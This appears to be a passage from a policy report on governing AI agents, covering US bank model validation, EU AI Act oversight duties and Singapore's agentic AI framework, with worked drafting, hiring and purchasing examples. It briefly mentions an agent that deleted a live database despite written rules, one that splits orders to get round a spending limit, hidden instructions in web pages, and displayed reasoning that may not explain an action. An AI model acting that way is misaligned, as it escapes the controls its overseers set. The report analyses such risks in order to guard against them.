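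An investigator who is behind schedule might also paste a case into a personal chatbot account that isn't in the inventory. This would bypass every later step and could disclose information the bank must legally keep secret.

**Risk tier.** By the logic of SR 26-2, the agent ranks high because it helps to meet a regulatory requirement. The OCC (2026) framework bases risk on consequences, human oversight and how much agency the bank delegates. In its example, a simple agent with the authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. Although this example seems to put our agent lower, the agent's work is not really internal, because the report goes to the government and may lead to an investigation of a customer.

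When the agent writes its draft probably matters more than either label. If the investigator has already decided to report, a poor draft wastes time or weakens the report. Before that decision, a reassuring summary from the agent can persuade the investigator to close the case, and perhaps nobody will look at it again. Drafting after the decision could go in a medium tier, while drafting before it belongs in the highest.

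**Validation.** Independent staff can test the agent on 200 closed cases, much as they would test a credit model on old loans. But a conventional credit model always gives the same answer for the same applicant, while the agent may write a different narrative on each run. The validators therefore run every case five times and find a serious error in 40 of the 1,000 drafts. Those could be eight cases that fail every time or 40 cases that each fail once. With one run per case, the validators would expect about eight errors either way and couldn't tell which pattern they had. Eight cases that always fail may have something in common, such as joint accounts, and the bank can keep such cases away from the agent. The bank can't screen out scattered failures this way, because any draft could contain an error.

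There is also no single correct narrative to compare a draft with, so validators can assess facts and judgement separately. They check every name, date and amount against the bank's records, and look in the case file for important facts that the draft omits. To assess whether a narrative explains the suspicion well, two experienced investigators can rate drafts without knowing whether the agent or a colleague wrote them. If they disagree about 15% of the human drafts, the bank can't reasonably expect them to agree more often about the agent's.

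Outcomes analysis fits worst, because a bank eventually sees which borrowers default but rarely learns whether a customer it reported was a criminal. The test on closed cases therefore measures agreement with the bank's experts, who may all miss the same things.

The investigator who checks the drafts is also part of the system, but a conventional validation would test only the model. Suppose 5% of drafts, or 150 a year, contain a serious error. If investigators catch 60% of errors planted in drafts as a test, and catch real ones at the same rate, about 60 faulty reports a year still go to the Treasury.

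Banks are used to approving a model for one stated purpose, and this practice also suits AI agents. A committee could approve an agent for drafting reports on condition that it drafts only after an investigator has decided to report, reads only the case file, and has no tool for filing reports or closing cases. Effective challenge means that the validators can delay the launch even if the department has already paid for the agent.

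The vendor may soon replace the version the committee approved, which is the weak point in this process. Vendors often let customers stay on a fixed version for a while, so a bank can validate the new version by rerunning its 200 cases before it switches. The bank has to repeat this validation with every update, and the approval should lapse if it doesn't. Since validation before use is still possible, the American Banker article defending the exclusion seems to go too far in calling traditional validation before use "nearly impossible" for systems whose behaviour changes after launch.

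A bank may also be unable to see how the vendor trained the model. Under SR 26-2, regulators expect banks to understand a vendor model's design and development data, though they accept that vendors may withhold proprietary details. With a large language model, the bank will have to rely mostly on its own tests. The agencies proposed new guidance on risks from outside suppliers in September and extended the comment period in November (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

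**Monitoring.** Suppose an update doubles the rate of serious errors from 5% to 10%. In one run of the 200 cases, the expected number of errors rises from 10 to 20, but the actual number varies by chance. If the bank sets the alarm at 16 errors, it will detect the doubling about 86% of the time, and an update that leaves the error rate unchanged will trigger the alarm about 4% of the time. A larger set of cases would make the test more reliable, and comparing the old and new drafts of each case would show what had changed.

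The bank must also be able to switch the agent off without missing the legal deadline. If it were off for two weeks, investigators would have to write about 115 narratives by hand, which would take 345 hours at three hours each. They may take longer if they have not written any themselves for two years.

### Restraint or gap

Supporters of the exclusion argue that any detailed rules would soon be out of date. The defence in American Banker describes the footnote as an honest admission of this, and maintains that banks still have a duty to manage the risk. It adds that banks also face risks from not using AI. Attackers can use AI to search for software flaws without waiting for approval, so a bank may be less safe if its defensive tools are stuck in a validation process designed for loan losses. This argument is good for security tools but weaker for the drafting agent, because the bank would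 lose little more than staff time if the agent were delayed by a month.

FINOS's *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026) describes the exclusion as a chance for the industry to shape the eventual rules. That chance depends on the request for information, so the delay to that request matters more.

The critical piece in American Banker agrees that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models and was slowing careful projects down, but objects that the agencies removed the framework without replacing it. Most banks have an AI committee, a list of approved tools and a ban on the rest, and the piece warns that these can make a risk look managed when it isn't. It argues that a ban is governance, rather than just an instruction, only if there is auditable evidence that people follow it and a defined consequence when they don't.

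Some politicians want firmer supervision. State attorneys general have asked Congress to take the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, Law360 reports in *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Harker (2026), however, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

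If the drafting agent causes the bank to miss a report, the bank has broken the law whether or not any guidance covers the agent. The exclusion removes an official description of the tests the bank should have run first. A bank with a strong risk department will run those tests anyway, so the exclusion does it little harm. It matters more at a bank that validates models mainly because an examiner will ask. The November framework gives examiners questions to ask, but a bank that answers them poorly hasn't violated anything unless its failings amount to an unsafe practice or a breach of law.

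### Singapore's broader approach

By contrast, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 that would cover generative AI and agents as well as older models. They would apply to all financial institutions, in proportion to their size and use of AI. The guidelines are separate from Singapore's framework for AI agents in all sectors.

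Many of the draft's steps would be familiar to an American validator. An institution identifies where it uses AI, keeps an inventory, and assesses each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. Controls cover the system's whole life, including testing, human oversight, outside suppliers and changes after launch. The draft gives the board and senior management explicit responsibility, whereas SR 26-2 no longer mentions the board.

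Reliance is an especially useful criterion for the drafting agent. An investigator who writes half of each narrative relies on the agent less than one who files its drafts unchanged, even though the technology is the same, so the risk rating can rise if investigators start to rely on it more. MAS guidelines aren't law, but MAS can consider a failure to follow them when it assesses an institution's risk, while a US bank would face no criticism solely for departing from SR 26-2.

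The proposal leaves the hard parts of validation to institutions, so a bank in Singapore would still have to decide how many times to run each case and what counts as a good narrative. MAS took comments on the draft until the end of January 2026, and the final wording may differ. It proposed a 12-month transition once it issues the guidelines.

### Does model governance prevent losses?

There is little direct evidence that this system reduces losses or errors. The agencies based the 2026 revision on supervisory experience and industry feedback, and the guidance contains no figures on losses that validation prevented. Such figures would be hard to produce because nobody finds out how much a rejected model would have lost. Comparing banks could also mislead. Those with the most thorough validation tend to have the most complicated models, so validation could appear to increase losses when they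 are compared with banks that use simpler models.

The 2008 crisis is the usual argument for model validation. It shows that bad models can contribute to enormous losses, but not that validators would have prevented those losses, since they might have made the same assumptions about house prices as the modellers.

A later failure is more instructive because the bank had validated its model. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives traded by its London office. That January, nine months after SR 11-7, the bank's model reviewers had approved a new way of calculating how much the office could lose on a bad day, which roughly halved the reported risk. The calculation relied on spreadsheets that someone updated by copying and pasting, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. The bank's own investigation concluded that the reviewers may have hurried under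 pressure from the business and overlooked flaws they could see. The reviewers were competent, but they may have lacked the influence to resist that pressure.

The case shows why a completed validation report is weak evidence. A single case can't show how often validation works, and the trades caused the loss, not the formula alone. A bank could learn more by planting known errors in a model and counting how many its validators find, or by recording which problems they found before launch and which appeared only afterwards.

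The $30 billion line may also help researchers measure what validation achieves. Banks just above and just below it are otherwise fairly similar, so if the larger ones keep validating thoroughly and the smaller ones cut back, researchers could compare the two groups' model errors over the next few years. But the guidance isn't binding on either group, so their validation practices may not differ enough for the comparison to be useful.

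## What EU law requires of overseers and their employers

The EU's AI Act covers generative AI and agents because its strictest duties depend mainly on what a system is for. US bank regulators left them out of their guidance on models because the technology is new and changing fast. The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses the system in its own work. An employer that buys a hiring tool is normally a deployer, but one that builds its own is also a provider.

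### Which systems are high-risk

The oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products. The others have a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

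Only specific uses within these areas count as high-risk, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness. Detecting money laundering to meet a firm's own legal duties is not a high-risk law enforcement use, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

Keeping a human in the loop does not take a system off the high-risk list. A provider can claim an exemption if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions or does preparatory work for an assessment. The Commission considers that a system goes beyond preparation if it recommends what to do in a particular case. A system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate, for example, their reliability or performance at work, cannot be exempted.

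Most office agents fall outside the rules because their purpose isn't on the list. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives desk booking and business travel planning as examples. An agent that pays refunds or repairs code would normally be outside too, even if it could do serious damage, such as deleting a company's database.

An agent's risk classification can change with its tasks. A scheduling agent becomes high-risk if it starts giving the best shifts to workers with the best punctuality and customer ratings. Agents that work together count as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person. Under the draft, a general-purpose assistant is also high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. According to European Commission guidance, an exclusion in the terms of service is not enough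 if the provider's advertising promotes those uses.

### What providers and employers owe

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The second column shows what this might mean in hiring:

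| Overseers must be able to | A recruiter might need |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies | Error rates for different groups of applicants |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A warning that a confident ranking can be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what a score of 80 means |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A way to put a rejected applicant back on the list |
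| Intervene or stop the system safely | A button that halts rejection emails |

These abilities correspond well to two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, causal power and epistemic access. The list protects less well against inattention, because an overseer can know about automation bias and still give in to it. The European recruiters and bankers who knew that their system could discriminate followed it as often as others followed a fair one. The list doesn't mention the overseer's motives.

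Article 26 sets the deployer's duties. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to believe the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Before using a high-risk system at work, they must tell the affected workers and their representatives.

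Employers remain free to organise the work, so the law sets no minimum review time or maximum miss rate. It sets a minimum number of reviewers in only one case. Before a deployer acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, at least two qualified people must confirm it separately, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. For large companies, breaches of Articles 14 and 26 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

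### Later deadlines and missing standards

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026 for Annex III uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 instead of August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an Annex III system on the EU market before the 2027 date comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. If a vendor released a hiring tool in November 2027, employers might therefore have no obligations under Article 26 until its design changed. This gives vendors a reason to postpone major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if they are not modified.

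There is still little official guidance on how to carry out oversight. The Act required guidelines on classification by February 2, 2026, but the European Commission didn't publish its draft until May 19. The draft isn't binding and leaves the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines.

Technical standards are also late. Authorities presume that a system which meets the EU's harmonised standards complies with the corresponding parts of the Act, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Providers therefore have no harmonised standard for human oversight, and each has to make its own case that people can oversee its system effectively.

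In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on November 27, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how the standards are developed. Her request matters for oversight because a standard could settle what "effectively" means in practice.

### The weaker duty on AI literacy

Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, including office agents that are not high-risk. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who use AI on their behalf. Since the Omnibus, they must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". The new text also specifies that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy for any individual.

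The change is smaller than it may look, since the old duty required only best efforts. An employer that does nothing still breaks the law. Employers have to consider what their staff already know, what they use AI for and whom the system affects, so a single video for everyone from programmers to recruiters would be hard to defend. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

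The softer wording makes little difference for high-risk systems. Once Article 26 applies, overseers must have the necessary competence and training, so an employer can't meet the requirement just by offering a course.

### When a decision is solely automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, is a separate rule that already applies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Rejecting a job applicant without human involvement is a standard example.

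An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Adding an employee who clicks "confirm" doesn't avoid Article 22. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, explains in TechDispatch (2025) that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated.

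In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. Article 22 of the GDPR may therefore still apply when a person makes the final decision.

The AI Act and the GDPR therefore treat human reviewers differently:

| | AI Act duties for high-risk systems | GDPR Article 22 |
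|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule | The system's intended purpose or its role in a regulated product | A significant decision made solely by automated means |
| Effect of a genuine human review | The system remains high-risk | The decision normally falls outside the rule |
| Effect of a token review | The employer may breach Article 26 | The decision still counts as automated |
| When it applies to hiring | From December 2, 2027 | Since May 2018 |

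In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, in a bill separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. One aim was to clarify when automation is necessary for a contract.

### An agent that shortlists job applicants

Suppose a company in Spain receives 1,000 applications for 20 trainee jobs. An AI agent reads the CVs, scores them against the job description, shortlists the top 100 and emails rejections to the other 900. A recruiter reviews the shortlist and can change it.

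This system is high-risk. The AI Act Service Desk classifies a very similar tool as high-risk even though recruiters can override its rankings. The company can't avoid this classification by having one agent extract the qualifications, another score them and a third compile the list. A separate tool that only schedules the interviews would be exempt, because it has no influence on who gets one.

The company's duties depend on where the agent came from:

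| Origin of the agent | Who is the provider |
|---|---|
| A vendor sells it for shortlisting | The vendor |
| The company builds it | The company |
| The company gives the task to a general office agent whose vendor clearly excludes hiring | The company, because it has changed the agent's purpose |
| The same, but the vendor doesn't consistently exclude hiring | Probably the vendor, under the draft guidelines |

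In all four cases the company is also the deployer. The third row is the easiest to overlook, since an employee in the personnel department could create such an agent in an afternoon by typing instructions. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) uses the example of creating an agent to sift CVs to show how an organisation takes on a provider's duties. The company would have to produce the technical documentation and show that people can oversee the agent. The original vendor wouldn't have to help, because it had ruled out this use.

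A company that buys a specialised tool mainly has to organise the review. The recruiter needs access to the original CVs and the authority to add applicants as well as remove them. The company must tell applicants that it uses AI, and if employees can also apply, it must inform its workers and their representatives. If the recruiter discovers that the agent marks down career breaks, which would disadvantage many women, the company has to consider whether to suspend the agent and report the problem.

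None of this solves the Article 22 problem. The recruiter reads the 100 shortlisted applications, but no human has considered the 900 rejected ones, so those rejections are solely automated decisions. Reading the rejected applications at three minutes each would take 45 hours.

Checking a random sample of 90 takes only four and a half hours. If the recruiter finds six applicants who deserved an interview, the agent has probably rejected about 60 in all, though the number could plausibly be between about 25 and 125. This is a useful test of the agent, but no human decides on the other 810 applicants.

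The company could argue that it needs automatic rejection before it can offer anyone a contract. The data protection authorities accept that this may be true of an employer with tens of thousands of applications. This company has 1,000 applications for 20 jobs. Reading them would take 45 hours, or a little over two hours per hire, so its argument is much weaker.

A safer design would use AI only to organise the information in the CVs into a searchable database. The Service Desk treats such a tool as exempt from the high-risk rules. Recruiters would still have to select candidates themselves, so the company would save less time.

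### Mistaken assumptions about oversight

Complying with these rules on paper doesn't ensure that oversight works. TechDispatch examines 12 assumptions that organisations commonly make about it, and illustrates them with cases such as these:

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises | Police in Durham, England, decided on custody themselves but frequently followed a computer's reoffending score |
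| Overseers have the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to change the algorithm that set English exam grades in 2020 |
| Overseers have the means to override | Polish job centre advisers had heavy workloads and unclear rules, and some managers forbade overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | In an experiment with 220 clinicians, simple explanations of wrong advice led to worse choices of antidepressant |
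| Overseers want to reduce risk | Australian officials had targets for the number of welfare debt notices and sent many without proper review |

These cases were chosen to illustrate failures, so they can't show how often oversight fails. The paper also disclaims any legal interpretation. But the cases help identify which problems the AI Act addresses. An employer that forbids overrides, as some Polish managers did, would deny its overseers the authority that Article 26 requires. The Act is harder to apply to the Australian problem, because neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions performance targets. Overseers could argue that a target that leaves no time for review means they lack "necessary support", but the Act doesn't define this term.

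TechDispatch recommends that organisations presume a process is automated when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. They would then design safeguards as if nobody were checking. This is sensible because organisations would have to show that their reviewers make a difference.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that, on the evidence, people can't do the oversight they require. The policies also do harm by letting a government agency answer concerns about a flawed algorithm with a promise that an official will check every decision. The agency can then introduce a system it might otherwise have had to reject.

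When the system causes harm, the official who failed to stop it is the obvious person to blame. The agency that bought the system and the company that sold it can more easily avoid responsibility. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the official takes the blame and this protects the technology's reputation.

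Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Private employers have no equivalent of democratic approval, although a works council or regulator could examine the evidence.

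The AI Act partly addresses this criticism. Providers must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and oversight is meant particularly for the risks that remain. Adding a human reviewer therefore can't make a defective system lawful. But providers of most Annex III systems, including hiring tools, assess their own compliance. A provider that overestimates what recruiters will notice may sincerely conclude that its system complies.

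### What the legal duty achieves

Defenders of the oversight duty can argue that it is useful even if overseers miss many errors, because it assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. Articles 14 and 26 place obligations on the provider and the deployer, so the company is fined for poor oversight, not the recruiter. A manager can still blame the recruiter internally, but the company can less easily escape legal liability that way.

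The duty also strengthens the overseer's position, because a recruiter who wants to stop the use of a popular tool, or who needs more time per application, can cite a legal requirement rather than rely on the employer's goodwill. This matters most when the overseer's judgement would cost the employer money.

People affected by a decision also gain someone to appeal to. Besides the rights in the GDPR, the AI Act entitles them to an explanation of the system's role in certain significant decisions. An appeal can make the review more accurate, because they may supply a fact the system didn't have, such as the reason for a two-year gap in a CV. However, it helps only those who know they can appeal and have the time.

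These benefits are good reasons to have an accountable person, but they don't refute Green's argument about errors. An overseer with full legal authority can still miss most errors. An appeal comes too late to prevent some of the harm, for example if the job has already gone to somebody else.

### Testing oversight before relying on it

A test could show whether the overseer adds anything beyond accountability. While the Act was still a proposal, *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) called for mandatory tests of oversight for every high-risk use. Walter interprets Green as wanting to abandon oversight, and replies that it can prevent harm in some settings, citing the child welfare workers who corrected wrong risk scores. Their positions are closer than Walter's reading suggests, because Green also wants evidence before an organisation relies on oversight.

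In its simplest form, Walter's test compares the results with human oversight to the results the system would have produced alone. It therefore counts both the errors that overseers correct and the good decisions they spoil.

Walter also wants the tests to measure whether feedback helps. In an experiment by Walter, Biermann and Horton, a simple explanation helped more people notice that an algorithm was biased but didn't improve their average decisions. Feedback on past decisions improved both. Feedback is most promising where the task and the system stay the same.

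Supporters of testing disagree about what should follow a failed test. Walter proposes limiting or prohibiting human oversight where it doesn't prevent harm or makes decisions worse. The opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine instead proposes keeping the system out of use if overseers can't prevent its biases. In hiring, removing the recruiter, as Walter's proposal could require, would make the decision solely automated and bring it under Article 22. Unless an exception applied, the company would have to stop using the agent for these decisions or find a form of review that works.

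The final Act mentions automation bias but doesn't expressly require either kind of test, though it arguably requires something close to one. Under Article 9, providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and the testing must ensure compliance with requirements that include Article 14. On this reading, a provider has to test whether people can oversee its system effectively, not merely whether it has a stop button. No court has settled the point, and the Act doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch.

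If tests were mandatory, a small employer couldn't afford a randomised trial for each tool. Providers could run the trials once and publish the results, while employers plant a few known errors among their own cases. Both are necessary because a provider can test its interface but not an employer's recruiters under their daily workload.

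## Singapore's framework for governing AI agents

The EU's oversight duties don't cover most office agents, such as one that buys supplies, but Singapore's published advice does. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced it in Davos on January 22, 2026, in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA released version 1.5 on May 20, with case studies and changes based on feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on June 5.

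The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. IMDA asks organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, make people accountable for it, use technical controls and tests, and prepare its users.

### Limits before launch

IMDA first asks whether a task suits an agent, since a fixed workflow is sometimes better. The possible damage depends on how much error the task tolerates, what data the agent can reach, whether it can change that data and whether anyone can undo the change. Mistakes are more likely if the agent plans its own steps, does complicated work or reads untrusted web pages, which may contain hidden instructions.

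The organisation then gives the agent only the tools and data it needs. IMDA prefers software-enforced limits over instructions in a prompt, so an agent that shouldn't delete files gets no tool for deleting them. PocketOS was relying on written rules when its agent deleted the live database.

The automation company Dayos applied similar reasoning to its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. An AI agent now handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

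A reviewer audits a sample of the automatic cases biweekly, which Dayos considers sufficient because these actions are reversible. That is doubtful for access requests, which are handled automatically. Dayos can withdraw access the agent granted by mistake, but it can't undo what somebody read or copied in the meantime.

### Identities, permissions and duties

IMDA recommends that each agent have its own verifiable identity, tied to a user, a department or a supervising agent. If five agents shared the purchasing manager's login, the log would show that the manager placed every order. The log should also record whether the agent acted independently or for a particular person. A central register lists all agents and their permissions, so staff can find and remove agents nobody needs.

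Permissions should cover only the current task or session, and the agent shouldn't be able to pass them on. As a rule of thumb, people can't give an agent more authority than they have. Existing login systems handle these limits poorly because they usually assume one person with fixed rights, while an agent may serve several people or start other agents.

A register also works only if departments report their agents. EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), a poll of US technology leaders, found that 52% of department-level AI projects ran without formal approval or oversight.

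IMDA holds the organisation that deploys an agent accountable for it, and advises using contracts to settle what outside companies owe. For a purchased agent, the duties might look like this:

| Party | Duties |
|---|---|
| Developer of the language model | Disclose what the model can do and how it handles data |
| Vendor of the agent | Provide narrow access keys, an identity for each agent and logs of its actions |
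| Organisation that deploys it | Choose the task, set limits, test and monitor the agent, and provide competent reviewers |
| Employee who uses it | Complete training, follow the usage policy and report faults |

If a vendor can't provide adequate controls, IMDA suggests finding an alternative or giving the agent a narrower task, such as one that doesn't involve sensitive data. Within the organisation, senior managers decide which uses to permit, product teams build and test the agent, and security staff set basic protections and try to break them.

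PwC Singapore divides the work on its report-drafting agent in a similar way. A named owner answers for its responsible use, and subject specialists check each draft for accuracy before anyone relies on it. This makes responsibility clear, but Deloitte's Australian report also had human reviewers, so PwC would still need evidence that its specialists open the sources.

### Human checkpoints

IMDA suggests requiring approval in four situations:

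| Situation | Examples |
|---|---|
| High stakes | Editing sensitive data; a final medical or legal decision |
| Irreversible action | Deleting data permanently; sending a message; making a payment |
| Unusual behaviour | Opening a database outside the agent's work; choosing a delivery route twice the usual length |
| A limit set by the user | Buying anything above a chosen price |

Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear, without pages of raw logs. For a simple action, the reviewer can just approve or reject. For a complicated plan, it may be more useful to let the reviewer edit it before the agent starts. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require a written reason for either decision, so that approving is not easier than rejecting.

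The Chinese technology company Tencent has its coding agent explain complicated commands in plain language, for example, that a command will back up a database without changing it. This helps people who can't read the command, but an agent that is wrong about what its command does may give a wrong explanation just as fluently. For risky actions, the screen should also show information that the agent didn't write, such as the name of the database and the number of records affected.

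IMDA also suggests showing a confidence score, although Chatrath and colleagues found that confidence predicts errors much less reliably in some models than in others. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the action by default.

Overseers need to know the subject and the agent's typical failures, such as inconsistent reasoning or reliance on an outdated policy. IMDA warns that the reasoning an agent displays may not accurately explain its action, so overseers have to compare the proposed action with the original request and the relevant records.

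To check whether oversight still works, IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take. It says a low override rate or a short response time "may signal" a problem. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from those of their colleagues, but this comparison will single out the careful reviewer if four out of five people approve everything in ten seconds.

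IMDA's list of audit measures doesn't include seeded errors, so an organisation could collect every measure on the list and still not know how many bad actions its reviewers let through.

### Testing the agent and preparing its users

IMDA wants organisations to test an agent's whole workflow, not only its final answer, before they launch it. The tests should show whether the agent uses the right tools in the right order and whether it asks for approval when it should. Organisations should repeat the tests because the same request can lead to different actions.

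Google and several Singapore government agencies tested an agent that helps people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that the application didn't need. In its logged reasoning, it sometimes treated these details as relevant or assumed that it had to include everything it had received. Testers could use this information to write more specific instructions. Checking only whether the form was complete would have missed the problem.

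IMDA then advises a gradual launch. GovTech, the government's technology agency, for example, first gave coding agents to its own developers, kept the agents away from critical systems and didn't let them connect to outside tools. It is now extending access to other agencies, and contractors will follow later.

Any change to the agent can make earlier tests obsolete. IMDA suggests a full review for a new model and a lighter one for small changes to the prompt. That distinction is risky because a single sentence can have a large effect, as it did in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Rerunning a standard set of tests after every change would be safer.

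People who deal with an agent, such as customers, should know that it is an agent, what it is allowed to do and which person they can contact. Employees who work with agents also need training, and enough practice at the underlying job to take over if an agent fails.

### A purchasing agent with a spending limit

Suppose a laboratory in Singapore receives 400 purchase requests a month. An agent reads each request, compares prices and places the order. IMDA's advice could lead to these rules:

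| Action | Rule | How the laboratory enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Read stock levels, prices and past orders | Automatic | Read-only access |
| Order up to S$500 from an approved supplier | Automatic, up to S$3,000 a day in total | The ordering system checks both limits |
| Order from S$500 to S$5,000 | Approved | The system holds the order for a purchasing officer |
| Order at a price more than 25% above the last one | Approved | The system compares the prices |
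| Order above the requesting employee's own spending limit | Approved | The system checks the employee's authority |
| Order above S$5,000 or sign a contract | Forbidden | The system refuses, and staff handle the purchase |
| Add a supplier or change its bank details | Forbidden | The agent has no tool for this |
| Pay an invoice | Forbidden | The accounts department pays after delivery |
| Change these limits | Forbidden | Only an administrator has access |

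If an order falls under several rules, the strictest applies. An employee who may spend only S$200 therefore can't use the agent to buy something for S$400 without approval.

IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but it also gives the example of requiring approval only above a set amount. The laboratory can reduce the risk of automatic orders by keeping payment separate from ordering and choosing suppliers that accept cancellations. Staff can then usually reverse a mistaken order for S$300.

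If 300 of the monthly orders are below S$500 and average S$150, the agent normally spends a little over S$2,000 per working day. The daily cap will rarely interrupt its work, but it prevents a fault from generating more than S$3,000 of automatic orders in a day. The agent could still get around the S$500 limit by splitting a S$1,200 purchase into three orders of S$400. It may try smaller quantities after the system refuses an order, without any intent to deceive. The ordering system should therefore add up a week's orders for the same employee and supplier before it applies the limit.

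If another 80 orders a month need approval, that adds about four reviews per working day, or less than seven hours a month at five minutes each. A useful request might include the agent's proposed order (40 chairs for S$3,200), the price per chair (S$80, compared with S$62 last time) and the laboratory's deadline for cancelling (5 p.m.). It should also link to the employee's original message, because without it the officer can't see that the employee asked for four chairs.

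Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses a comparable limit for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total transfer, and secure hardware blocks any action outside the authorised limits. The agent never receives salaries or bank details, so an attacker can't trick it into revealing them.

### What organisations report

Developers of working agents also describe tight limits on their autonomy. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover 86 systems in use or in pilot projects. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question about steps, 68% said their agent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five.

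Pan and colleagues also report that 74% of systems depend primarily on human evaluation. That figure comes from 31 answers to a question that allowed several choices, so it shows that people take part in evaluation but not that systems depend primarily on them. Evaluation also includes testing during development, which isn't the same as having a human in the loop for each action.

All the interviewed teams that used an AI model as a judge also had people review its work. Two teams sent outputs with low confidence scores to experts and also checked a random sample of those with high scores. The sample gives people a chance to find errors that the judge was confident about.

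A more recent survey seems to show much less supervision. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Between 54% and 59%, depending on the type of AI, said their systems could act within set rules without routine review or complete whole processes without human approval (Pogorelec, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, 2026). The survey is part of a report by Avanade (Gadgets Magazine, *79 percent of APAC firms say AI spending is too incremental*, 2026), a consultancy that sells AI services and so benefits if companies believe they need help.

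These results don't necessarily contradict those of Pan and colleagues. The later survey covers chatbots, predictive models and conventional process automation as well as agents, and managers may not know exactly how their systems work. Letting a system act within set rules without routine review can also be good governance. The laboratory's agent would be acting this way when it orders a S$20 box of gloves.

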